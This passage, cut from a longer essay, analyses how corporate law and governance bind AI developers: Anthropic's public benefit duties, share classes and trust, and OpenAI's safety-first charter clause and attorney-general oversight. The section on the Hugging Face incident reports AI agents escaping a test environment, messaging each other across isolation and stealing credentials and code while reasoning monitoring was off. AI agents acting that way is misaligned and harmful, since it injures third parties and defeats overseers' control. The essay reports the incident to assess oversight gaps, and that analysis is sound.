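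For a company of Anthropic's size, these two amounts are very far apart. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the company put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the total, into a fund for public benefit. That implies roughly 17 billion shares altogether. Two percent would be about 340 million shares, worth $28 billion at the offer price of $83. The dollar threshold is much easier to meet:

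$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100 shares

That is a little over one millionth of the company. A group of 241 people with 100 shares each could reach it. The number of shares needed falls as the share price rises. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, sold shares for about $90 to $92 each on November 27, according to Rao's *SEC Form 4* (2026). At those prices, about 22,000 shares would be enough.

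Many investment funds could therefore sue, and so could some employees, who may know much more about what the board was told. But a derivative suit must also meet the usual requirements. For example, someone who first bought shares in the IPO couldn't bring one over a model the board approved a month earlier.

A court that found a breach could order the board to stop what it was doing or to reconsider. But to prevent a dangerous release, shareholders would have to learn of it and sue before it happened. Damages are unlikely unless the directors had a conflict of interest, and any money would go to the company.

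Shareholders could also use the balancing duty to argue for less caution. A hedge fund with $2 million of stock could claim that Anthropic's board had spent so much on safety that it neglected investors' financial interests. The fund would have a stronger financial reason to pay for a lawsuit than a shareholder worried about harm to strangers.

More than thirteen years after the statute took effect, no Delaware court appears to have decided whether a PBC's board struck a lawful balance. The first judge to do so will have much freedom to interpret the duty, but the shareholders are unlikely to win because of the wording of section 365(b).

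### Whether the form changes conduct

Law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon doubt that becoming a PBC changes much. In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), they point out that shareholders have much the same control over a PBC as over any other company. They also read the purpose statements of the most economically significant PBCs and found most of the statements too vague and aspirational to matter legally, or even to serve as a reliable check on the company.

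Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, is a good example. Its charter commits it to making the industries it serves more productive and creating high-quality jobs where it operates. A profitable software company would very likely do both anyway.

Compliance with reporting rules has been poor too. Haskell Murray, another law professor, examined a sample of benefit corporations, a similar legal form in other states, and found in 2015 that fewer than one in ten had produced the required report. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Davidoff Solomon found in *The Future or Fancy?* (2021) that profit-seeking venture capital firms invest in PBCs, which suggests these investors don't expect the form to cost them much.

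There is little evidence about what the PBC form adds, and better evidence would be hard to get. Companies that choose to become PBCs probably differ from other companies anyway, so comparing the two groups wouldn't show the effect of the legal form. Few PBCs have listed shares. Ortutay's examples are Veeva, the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, which rarely have to choose between large profits and public safety. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit gets expensive.

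A company can also stop being a PBC fairly easily. The original statute required approval from two-thirds of the shares. Since 2020 the law has required only an ordinary majority, once the board has agreed, although a company can set a higher threshold in its charter. How long the mission lasts therefore depends heavily on who controls the board and the votes.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

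Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI, with the aim of making humanity better off in the long run. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 charter referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement." Both versions make developing advanced AI part of the purpose. Directors could appeal to the word "responsible" to justify delaying a model, but to justify stopping AI development altogether, they would have to rely on the interests of the people the technology endangers.

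Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 with five classes of common stock, which separate votes from profits almost completely.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9 percent of the general vote, shared among them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
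| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

The general vote covers most shareholder decisions, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent of the company's stock and Google's at 13.4 percent, but neither has a general vote on those shares. The seven founders would keep their 50.1 percent of that vote even if they gave away nearly all their ordinary stock.

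The founders can use that power only if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, according to Lichtenberg, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The power ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

After that, Anthropic plans to divide the board into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Staggered terms slow down a hostile takeover because a buyer can't replace all the elected directors at once. They also make it harder for ordinary shareholders to remove directors who perform badly.

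### How the seven directors get their seats

Three directors win their seats in the general vote, so the founders can decide all three elections when they agree. Before the IPO, one of these seats belonged to investors. Anthropic created it in 2023 so that investors' views "will be directly represented on the board into the future." Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, held the seat, and the founders now have the votes to replace her.

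The trust elects the other four directors, but it can't fill one of those seats alone. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, when the trust picks this "designated" director or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and put the decision to a vote of the employees.

Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust's choice of directors. Nasdaq, which lists Anthropic's shares, normally requires independent directors to choose nominees. Amodei can serve because Nasdaq exempts companies that someone controls, and, according to KSL, Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of its board.

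Class E stock seems to exist mainly to give employees their role. Before the filing, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) described it as a tie-breaker on some issues. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees lose this stock if they go to work for a competitor. Class E pays nothing, but many holders also own ordinary shares or options. In a dispute like OpenAI's in 2023, they might side with whoever seemed more likely to protect the value of those shares. They might also be stricter about safety than the board, since many joined Anthropic for its mission. Either way, the trust can't be sure of a fourth vote unless the committee or the employees accept its candidate.

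In late October 2026, the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists them: Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Razavi and the two Amodeis. Under the charter in force just before the IPO, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so a board split between these two groups would have done what he wanted.

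### What became of the investors' "kill switch"

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it called the arrangement an experiment and kept a way to end it. It described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained more board seats, because the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

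Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the later threshold under one route as 85 percent of the voting power. That threshold took effect a year after the trust's board majority was due to phase in. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives the phase-in date as the earlier of May 24, 2027, and eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion.

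AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't published the trust's details or shown that it could do anything shareholders disliked. The objection had some force, because trustees who know that investors can abolish their trust may avoid decisions that would provoke investors to do so.

By September 2026 the charter no longer contained the override, and loops found nothing else in it that let other shareholders overrule the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes. From this, loops inferred that any remaining override had to be in the trust agreement, which was private at the time. Anthropic filed its trust and founder agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, according to Rijo.

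Commentators on the filing disagree about who can now overrule the trust. According to the headline of Gioino's article, "Wall Street can veto" Anthropic's safety mission. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help, which is consistent with the rule for the designated seat.

Even if the trust agreement still contains a shareholder override, the new shares make it much harder for outside investors to use. If the agreement counts general votes, Class A holders have only 49.9 percent, so no supermajority is possible without the founders. If it counts all shares equally, Amazon and Google together own 28 percent, enough to block an 85 percent majority. Either way, public shareholders angry about a costly safety decision couldn't end the trust by themselves. The trustees have more reason to worry about a disagreement with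 the founders.

### What trustees, directors and founders owe

Anthropic's trustees, directors and founders all have fiduciary duties, but they don't owe the same thing.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve a purpose rather than particular beneficiaries. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the arrangement, which the three helped design as the company's outside counsel. The trust's purpose matches the company's, and the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. English judges struck down Ann Cracherode's gift because it was neither charitable nor for anyone in particular, but a Delaware statute now allows private trusts of this kind.

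The statute allows the trust agreement to name who can enforce the trust. According to Morley and colleagues, the agreement names Anthropic and groups of shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. This is a serious weakness because, if the trustees did nothing while Anthropic took reckless risks, only Anthropic and investors who might be profiting from those risks could sue them. Since the trust isn't a charity, no attorney general has the job of supervising it as one.

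Directors elected by the trust have the same duties as Anthropic's other directors, including the duty to balance. A trustee who thinks a model is dangerous can explain why and vote to replace a director who disagrees, but can't order that director to vote against releasing the model.

The founders are controlling shareholders because they have a majority of the general vote. If they got Anthropic to buy a company that one of them owned, a court could examine whether the deal was fair, unless the deal qualified for the protections in a 2025 Delaware law. In a 2024 case about the store chain Sears Hometown, the Court of Chancery held that a controller who uses its votes to change how a company is run must not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence. Under the 2025 law, however, controllers don't owe damages for carelessness alone.

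The balancing duty binds the board, so the founders don't owe it when they vote as shareholders. They could replace a cautious director with a less cautious one, and it would be hard to show that they had breached any duty unless they were acting in bad faith or for private benefit. Dario and Daniela Amodei do owe the balancing duty when they act as directors.

The trust might also count as a controlling shareholder, because Delaware's 2025 definition includes anyone with the right to choose a majority of the board. A court would have to decide whether the special rule for the designated seat excludes the trust from that definition. The answer may rarely matter, since the trustees have no shares of their own to profit from.

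Suppose Anthropic's directors read worrying test results, discuss them for a day and vote to release the model. All five trustees think this is a terrible mistake. The directors have probably met their duty, because they were informed and had no conflict. The founders haven't done anything as shareholders. The trustees can replace three directors and try to replace a fourth, but by then the model may already be released. The public would then bear the risk even though everyone may have followed the law.

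According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees can also ask the company for information. Under the 2023 agreement, Anthropic could refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid a clearly disproportionate expense.

### Why Anthropic chose this design

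In 2023, Anthropic based its argument on externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. It expected ordinary corporate governance to serve the public less well as externalities grew, and it thought those from AI might be larger than any before. Law and social norms hadn't caught up with the technology, so the company wanted its own governance to make up for some of what they lacked.

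Becoming a PBC gave the directors permission to consider the public but no incentive to do so. Anthropic observed that elections, lawsuits and pay in stock all push directors toward shareholders' financial interests. The trust was supposed to push the other way, mainly in rare situations with extreme stakes. For example, the company wanted its leaders to have a reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of trying above all to be first to market. It didn't expect the trust to interfere in everyday business.

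This is a good account of the problem, but the trust addresses only part of it. The trust changes who elects most of the directors. It doesn't stop the company from paying directors in stock, and shareholders are still the only people who can sue them.

Anthropic's argument for the founders' extra votes is different, and depends on trusting particular people. The registration statement calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to KSL. They have spent years on that mission, and each has promised to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic stock. But Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so each would still have about $4 billion in stock after giving away that much. The 2023 argument was that the public needs someone with no financial stake to watch over the people who have one,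 and the founders don't meet that condition for the three seats they control.

### Objections to the trust

Some critics question how independent the trustees are. Anthropic's board chose the first five. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote, after giving the board's nominating committee advance notice. According to Zinner, they serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

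When Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, had joined the trust, it stressed that trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. This independence removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't give the public a say in choosing trustees or a way to remove one who does nothing.

Mowshowitz has a different complaint, that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its membership supports his view. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an organization that studies how to keep AI systems under human control. By October 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist and Bernanke. They have a lot of experience with institutions and risk, but none of them made a career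 in AI safety research. They would have to rely on other people, probably including Anthropic's own staff, to tell them whether a model was dangerous. The fifth seat was empty, so the trust could have appointed an AI safety researcher.

It is also unclear who makes the final decision on releasing a risky model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to leave that decision to the board. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. But if managers can approve a release without asking the board, the trust's influence over the board may come too late to affect the decision.

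Anthropic's financial commitments could also limit the directors' freedom. According to Zinner, the company has promised to pay about $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, nearly all of it for computing power. That averages nearly $18 billion a quarter, more than the $16.8 billion the company took in from July to September. A board that delayed a model for three months of tests would give up some revenue and still owe the money. Rijo reports that Google's funding agreement also allows Google to make its payments depend on revenue targets, and $10 billion of that funding was still undrawn after the IPO.

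For now, the board can afford to delay a model. Anthropic raised about $117 billion after costs from the IPO and a concurrent private share sale, which would cover more than a year and a half of commitments at that rate. Directors will find delay harder once the company has spent that money on more chips.

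## OpenAI's safety-first clause and the attorneys general

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has changed who elects its directors, but it has also changed what they owe. Since October 2025, its charter has forbidden them to consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety or security questions. This clause is stricter than the balancing duty that Anthropic's directors owe, and two state attorneys general can act if OpenAI's nonprofit fails to uphold it. But OpenAI hasn't published a definition of a safety question, and most of the people who would enforce the clause are also directors bound by it.

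### How the clause came about

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business, keep a minority stake, and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Fried and Reiter connect the plan to SoftBank, which had made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing its capped-profit company.

The plan needed the cooperation of two attorneys general. Kathy Jennings of Delaware supervises the nonprofit because it is a Delaware corporation, and Rob Bonta of California does so because it operates and holds charitable assets there. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings is the legal representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity." She can therefore go to court on their behalf, though she is elected only by voters in Delaware, which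 has about a million people.

The campaign against the plan began with Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. It argued that OpenAI's mission was always to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, not to build AGI, and that the nonprofit would breach its duty to the public if it gave up control over how OpenAI develops AGI. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control. Not For Private Gain replied that this wasn't enough because, even if the nonprofit chose every director of the new public benefit corporation, those directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the charter gave them one.

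The final charter did so, but only for safety and security. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on October 27, and Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day. The final terms met some but not all of the coalition's objections.

| What the coalition wanted to keep | December 2024 plan | Final terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | No | Only on safety and security |
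| Nonprofit control | No | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and must approve safety decisions |
| Oversight by the attorneys general | Almost none | Covers the nonprofit's use of its powers and the terms of the agreements |
| Mostly independent directors | Not required | Required, but the company's board decides who is independent |
| Nonprofit control over AGI once it exists | No | No, apart from the powers above |
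| Promise to help a safer rival | Not mentioned | The company must publish the Charter, but its certificate of incorporation doesn't include the promise |
| Profits above the old cap | Not mentioned | No; the nonprofit got 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares |

Not For Private Gain judged the result much better than the first plan but still contrary to the nonprofit's mission. The nonprofit's biggest loss may be control over AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI. When they did, the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all.

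### What the clause requires

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's board "must solely consider the Mission" and may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest," according to the charter text that Fried and Reiter quote. On other issues, the directors owe the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation.

If three more months of safety tests would cost $5 billion in sales, Anthropic's directors are allowed to weigh that loss against the danger to the public. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to count it as a loss to shareholders, and they may consider employees and suppliers only as part of humanity.

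In the earlier example, an ordinary PBC's board could decline to spend $30 billion on precautions that would prevent $100 billion of expected damage. OpenAI's board could do so only if it honestly believed that using the money another way would do more for humanity.

Directors can still consider money as a means to the mission. A director might argue that OpenAI needs the $5 billion to pay for safety research, or that a less careful rival would use the three months to take the lead. The clause seems to permit both arguments because both are about what happens to humanity. A judge could ask only whether the director believed the argument or was using it as a pretext for protecting the share price.

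The nonprofit's own wealth creates a similar problem. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation's stake was worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, with another $26.8 billion in rights to shares. The Foundation is a shareholder, so the clause, read literally, rules out considering its financial interests too. This holds even if a director argues that a higher share price helps humanity because the Foundation plans to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and protecting society from AI's dangers.

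The charter also states that the board has already "considered the appropriate balance" of the interests a PBC must weigh. The drafters probably included this because Delaware's statute requires PBC directors to balance those interests, and shareholders might have challenged a clause that abolished the requirement. No court appears to have ruled on whether the statement satisfies the statute.

### The release from liability

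Directors and officers who follow the clause have no "liability whatsoever" to the company or its shareholders for doing so. The release also covers anyone who is "facilitating compliance," such as an executive who delays a product launch so the board can see more test results. Fried and Reiter think this leaves investors with very little protection, since directors who wiped out most of the company's value would have a complete defense if they were acting for the mission on a safety question.

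The release doesn't protect a director who approves a dangerous model to increase revenue, but that director may not need its protection. OpenAI's charter also contains the usual waiver of damages, so a shareholder would have to prove bad faith, which probably includes knowingly violating the charter. Shareholders may also have little reason to sue over a decision that made them money.

The release therefore strongly protects cautious directors from investors, but investors have little reason to make careless directors follow the clause. Enforcing it falls mainly to the Foundation and the attorneys general.

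### Which decisions count as safety decisions

Releasing a model that can break into computer systems is plainly a safety and security issue. It is less clear whether the clause covers lobbying against a law that would require safety tests, signing a contract with the military, or committing to years of payments for chips, which could make a later delay unaffordable. Not For Private Gain criticized the clause for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission.

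The charter doesn't seem to define safety and security issues. Under the agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025), they include everything the members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee do and decide in that role. To apply this definition, one has to know what the committee may decide. A board resolution of September 15, 2024, describes the committee's powers, and a separate contract gives the committee approval rights over the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published neither document.

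Fried and Reiter expect the clause to apply very broadly because many AI projects involve some safety issue. If they are right, directors will often have to ignore profit. But OpenAI's managers first decide whether to bring a question to the board or the committee as a safety matter. If managers treat a change in how a model reasons as a way to cut costs, for example, the directors may never learn that it also makes the model harder to monitor.

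A judge would probably be reluctant to overrule the board's classification if the directors had thought about it honestly. Directors who wanted to weigh profit would therefore have an incentive to interpret "safety" narrowly. The Safety and Security Committee limits this incentive because the company's directors must follow the clause on any matter that the committee properly takes up.

### When caution also has a cost

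The clause puts OpenAI's mission first, though it is often called a safety-first rule. The mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity." In the earlier example, delaying the model's release by a year would lead to a million deaths by holding up medical research and save 800,000 lives on average by making extinction less likely. A director who voted to release the model because of the medical research would be obeying the clause.

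The word "safely" does appear in the charter, but in a sentence about what the company "may" do, such as support efforts to develop and distribute the technology safely. Fried and Reiter describe the 2019 mission as ensuring that "safe AGI is developed" and benefits everyone, but leave out "safe" when they describe the 2025 mission. OpenAI also dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, in the last of six changes over nine years, according to Fortune (2026).

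Jennings seems to read the mission as leaning toward caution. When she announced the deal, she described a governance structure that "requires primacy for safety and security." A court might give that some weight, since OpenAI accepted the terms to win her approval. But her description isn't in the charter, and a director could reasonably answer that humanity includes people who die waiting for a cure.

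OpenAI's procedures favor caution more than its mission does. The committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds, but nothing in the agreements lets it force a release that the company doesn't want. If the company's board thinks a delay would do more harm than good and the committee disagrees, the committee's decision stands and the release is delayed. This rule doesn't explain how to compare lives lost to delay with lives lost to an accident.

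The thresholds come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. As of September 2026, OpenAI had last updated the policy in April 2025, and it contained no safeguards for models with "critical" abilities, the most dangerous level. OpenAI was supposed to add them before any model reached that level, but in August it concluded that its Astra models might already have done so in hacking. It paused some of their training and testing and promised to update the policy. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was inventing safeguards at the moment it needed them.

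### The Foundation and its committee

The Foundation holds Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them at any time. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or create new shares that vote on directors.

Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine. Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use this power against directors they thought took the mission too seriously. Fried and Reiter think the power matters little, because the Foundation would choose the replacements and could pick people with the same views.

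The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. The California agreement also lets them decide whether to give up the Class N stock, and with it their control of the company. They would have to believe that giving it up served the mission, and an attorney general could sue if they didn't.

The Safety and Security Committee handles more specific decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He can't sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and must receive everything its directors get.

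Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for model delays twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the committee has an effect, but it is hard to judge how large, because Not For Private Gain found no public details about when the delays happened or why the committee asked for them.

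### Two boards with mostly the same people

Kolter was at first the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had promised to have a second within a year. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's first year under the agreements, OpenAI met the deadline by appointing Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, on September 9, 2026. The other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors serve on both boards.

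If the Foundation had to decide whether to remove the company's directors for putting revenue ahead of safety, those nine would be judging themselves. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence that it has done so, at least through the committee.

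The overlap does have advantages. Directors of the company know what is happening inside it, whereas a separate board might depend on whatever managers chose to report. On safety questions, both boards owe their duty to the mission alone, so a director who serves on both doesn't face conflicting duties. Fried and Reiter even see the overlap as a source of power for the Foundation, because its directors run the company themselves instead of relying on people they appoint.

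The harder problem is that the same directors must consider investors in most business decisions but disregard them in decisions about safety. Pricing, fundraising and acquisitions all fall under the balancing duty, and directors could carry habits from those decisions into safety decisions. OpenAI's remedy is an annual training session on the directors' duties, which its own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

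Many of the directors also have business reasons to want OpenAI to grow. Not For Private Gain counts six of the company's nine directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July 2026 run the digital bank Nubank and the bank BNY, both large corporate customers of OpenAI. These ties don't show that any director has acted disloyally, but a board on which most members had none would be more believable when it said that money had played no part in a decision.

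The Foundation also has a financial reason to hurry. It will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee toward release.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code.

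OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs. According to Not For Private Gain, staff responding to suspicious activity on June 27 traced it to the test but advised that stopping the test "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. The company's system for monitoring models' reasoning wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI realized its own models were responsible for the attack only after Hugging Face publicly reported it.

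Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the clause because of this and other incidents. The suspicion seems fair, but the incident doesn't prove a breach. The clause controls what directors may consider in their decisions, and employees made the known decisions here. Those employees may have been careless without thinking about shareholders at all. It isn't publicly known whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes.

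The incident does show how much the clause depends on information, since directors can't put the mission first on a question that never reaches the board. The committee's members work part-time, and the coalition found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company. When Taylor testified in May, he described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." The attorneys general had insisted on keeping the committee in the nonprofit so that the company wouldn't be the only judge of its own safety.

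### What the attorneys general can do

If OpenAI's directors released a model two months early to get strong sales figures before selling shares to the public, they would break the clause. But the attorneys general supervise charities, and the company isn't one, so they probably couldn't sue its directors for this as they could sue a charity's directors.

Jennings and Bonta would have to go through the Foundation. Its directors must use their powers for the mission, so either attorney general could sue them for leaving the company's directors in place, or for letting the committee approve the release for commercial reasons. Because the two boards overlap, most of the defendants would be the people who made the original decision.

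California's Department of Justice also has a contract with OpenAI, under which disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco and which ends only if both sides consent. If OpenAI stopped giving Kolter the information he must receive, for example, California could ask a judge to order the company to resume. But the contract sets no penalty for a breach, and Bonta would find it much harder to prove that directors had secretly thought about revenue than that they had withheld a document.

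Both states should at least get some warning of major changes. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the mission, a change of control or a reduction in its own rights. Bonta can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The notice doesn't give him a veto, so if he objected he would have to persuade OpenAI or a judge.

For everyday oversight, senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least annually. But OpenAI supplies most of the information. Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require a written record, made at the time, of the committee's reasons for each important decision. This improvement would take little effort and would give a court something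 to examine besides the directors' later recollections.

Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom," but a lawsuit would probably come after the release. The state could seek better conduct in the future, but it couldn't recall a model that criminals had already used.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder and donor, sued OpenAI and its leaders in federal court in 2024. He argued that they had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations by turning OpenAI toward profit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring while the case was pending, and the jury found against Musk in May 2026.

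Musk could try to get around the usual limits on who may enforce a charity's duties because he claimed that OpenAI had accepted his gifts on certain conditions. Someone who has never given OpenAI anything couldn't make that argument, even if its models put them in great danger. A win for Musk would therefore have done little to let the public enforce OpenAI's mission.

The verdict also did not test the 2025 clause. Musk sued more than a year before the clause existed, and the jury didn't have to decide whether directors had considered profit in a particular safety decision. The attorneys general can still bring a case over such a decision.

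The trial's testimony may have helped the public more than its verdict. Kolter testified about the delays and Taylor described the Foundation. Neither attorney general had published anything as specific about how the committee was using its powers.

### Plans to sell shares to the public

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026, that it had confidentially submitted the paperwork for a stock market listing but hadn't decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In August its finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. As of September, Not For Private Gain knew of no amendments to the charter since the restructuring.

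A listing wouldn't automatically weaken the clause. The Foundation controls OpenAI through its Class N stock, so it could sell or lose much of its 26 percent stake and still appoint every director. But with the Foundation's approval, OpenAI could rearrange its share classes before listing, as Anthropic did. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract will survive.

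If OpenAI went public, more shareholders would be able to sue over the balancing duty. While it is private, they need a 2 percent stake, which was worth about $17 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Once it is listed, $2 million of stock would be enough. Most of those investors would presumably care more about profit than safety, and they could argue that a costly decision had nothing to do with safety and that the board should have considered their interests. To decide such a case, a judge might have to define "safety and security" for the first time.

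Selling shares to the public could also lead to the release of the missing documents, as it did with Anthropic's trust agreement. If OpenAI files the contract that gives the committee its approval rights, outsiders can check which decisions those rights cover.

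## Which duty best supports enforceable safety obligations

Changing whom directors serve can change which decision they should make, but it rarely gives a judge anything to check. A duty to do a particular thing, such as finish a named test before releasing a model, is much easier to enforce. In late 2026, the American rules closest to this were state AI laws, which mostly require developers to keep safety promises they wrote themselves.

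### One decision under every duty

Suppose a developer has a new model ready. Releasing it now would earn $10 billion, with a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster. Waiting for more tests would cut the chance to 0.02 percent but reduce the earnings to $7 billion. A disaster would destroy the $1 trillion company, take $5 trillion off the value of other listed companies, and cost everyone else $15 trillion.

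For the company's own shareholders, releasing now is worth $10 billion minus 0.1 percent of $1 trillion, or $9 billion, while waiting is worth $6.8 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other groups. It assumes that the company's staff and suppliers would bear $500 billion of the damage, and it treats diversified shareholders as the owners of all listed companies. The last column gives the smallest cut in the chance of disaster that would justify giving up $3 billion; waiting cuts it by 0.08 percentage points.

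| Whose gains and losses count | Release now ($bn) | Wait ($bn) | Better choice | Cut in risk that justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's shareholders | 9 | 6.8 | Release | 0.3 points |
| The whole team | 8.5 | 6.7 | Release | 0.2 points |
| Diversified shareholders | 4 | 5.8 | Wait | 0.05 points |
| Everyone | −11 | 2.8 | Wait | 0.014 points |

Shareholder primacy therefore favors releasing now. To justify waiting, a board would have to believe that it would bring shareholders another $2.2 billion, perhaps through customers' trust. Team production also favors releasing now unless the team would lose more than $3.75 trillion, and researchers or suppliers who hold stock may press for release. Diversified shareholders should want to wait, but the judge in *McRitchie* refused to require directors to serve shareholders' interests as diversified investors.

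A balancing duty gives no answer until someone decides how much harm to outsiders counts. Let w be the weight that directors give to each dollar of the $20 trillion that people would lose other than as the company's shareholders. In billions of dollars, the two choices are then worth:

Release now: 9 − 20w

Wait: 6.8 − 4w

Waiting is better when w, the weight a director gives outsiders' losses, is above about 0.14, because 16w is then more than 2.2. No balancing statute sets w. A director who counts outsiders' losses at 10 cents on the dollar should vote to release, one who counts them at 20 cents should vote to wait, and both have balanced the interests as the law requires.

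Under a mission-only rule like OpenAI's, directors can't count shareholders' extra $3 billion as a gain. Waiting would prevent $16 billion of expected harm outside the company, so they should wait unless they honestly believe that an earlier release would do humanity at least that much good, for example by speeding up medical research. A duty to humanity leads to a similar comparison, but shareholders' gains also count, as do users' gains, which the table leaves out. If having the model sooner were worth more than $13.8 billion to users, beyond what they paid for it, releasing now would do the most good overall.

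All these answers depend on guesses about risk. If a board put both chances ten times lower, at 0.01 and 0.002 percent, releasing now would be worth $7.9 billion to everyone combined, compared with about $6.6 billion for waiting. Directors who want to release a model can therefore usually find a risk estimate that justifies it, no matter to whom they owe their duties.

### What a plaintiff would have to prove

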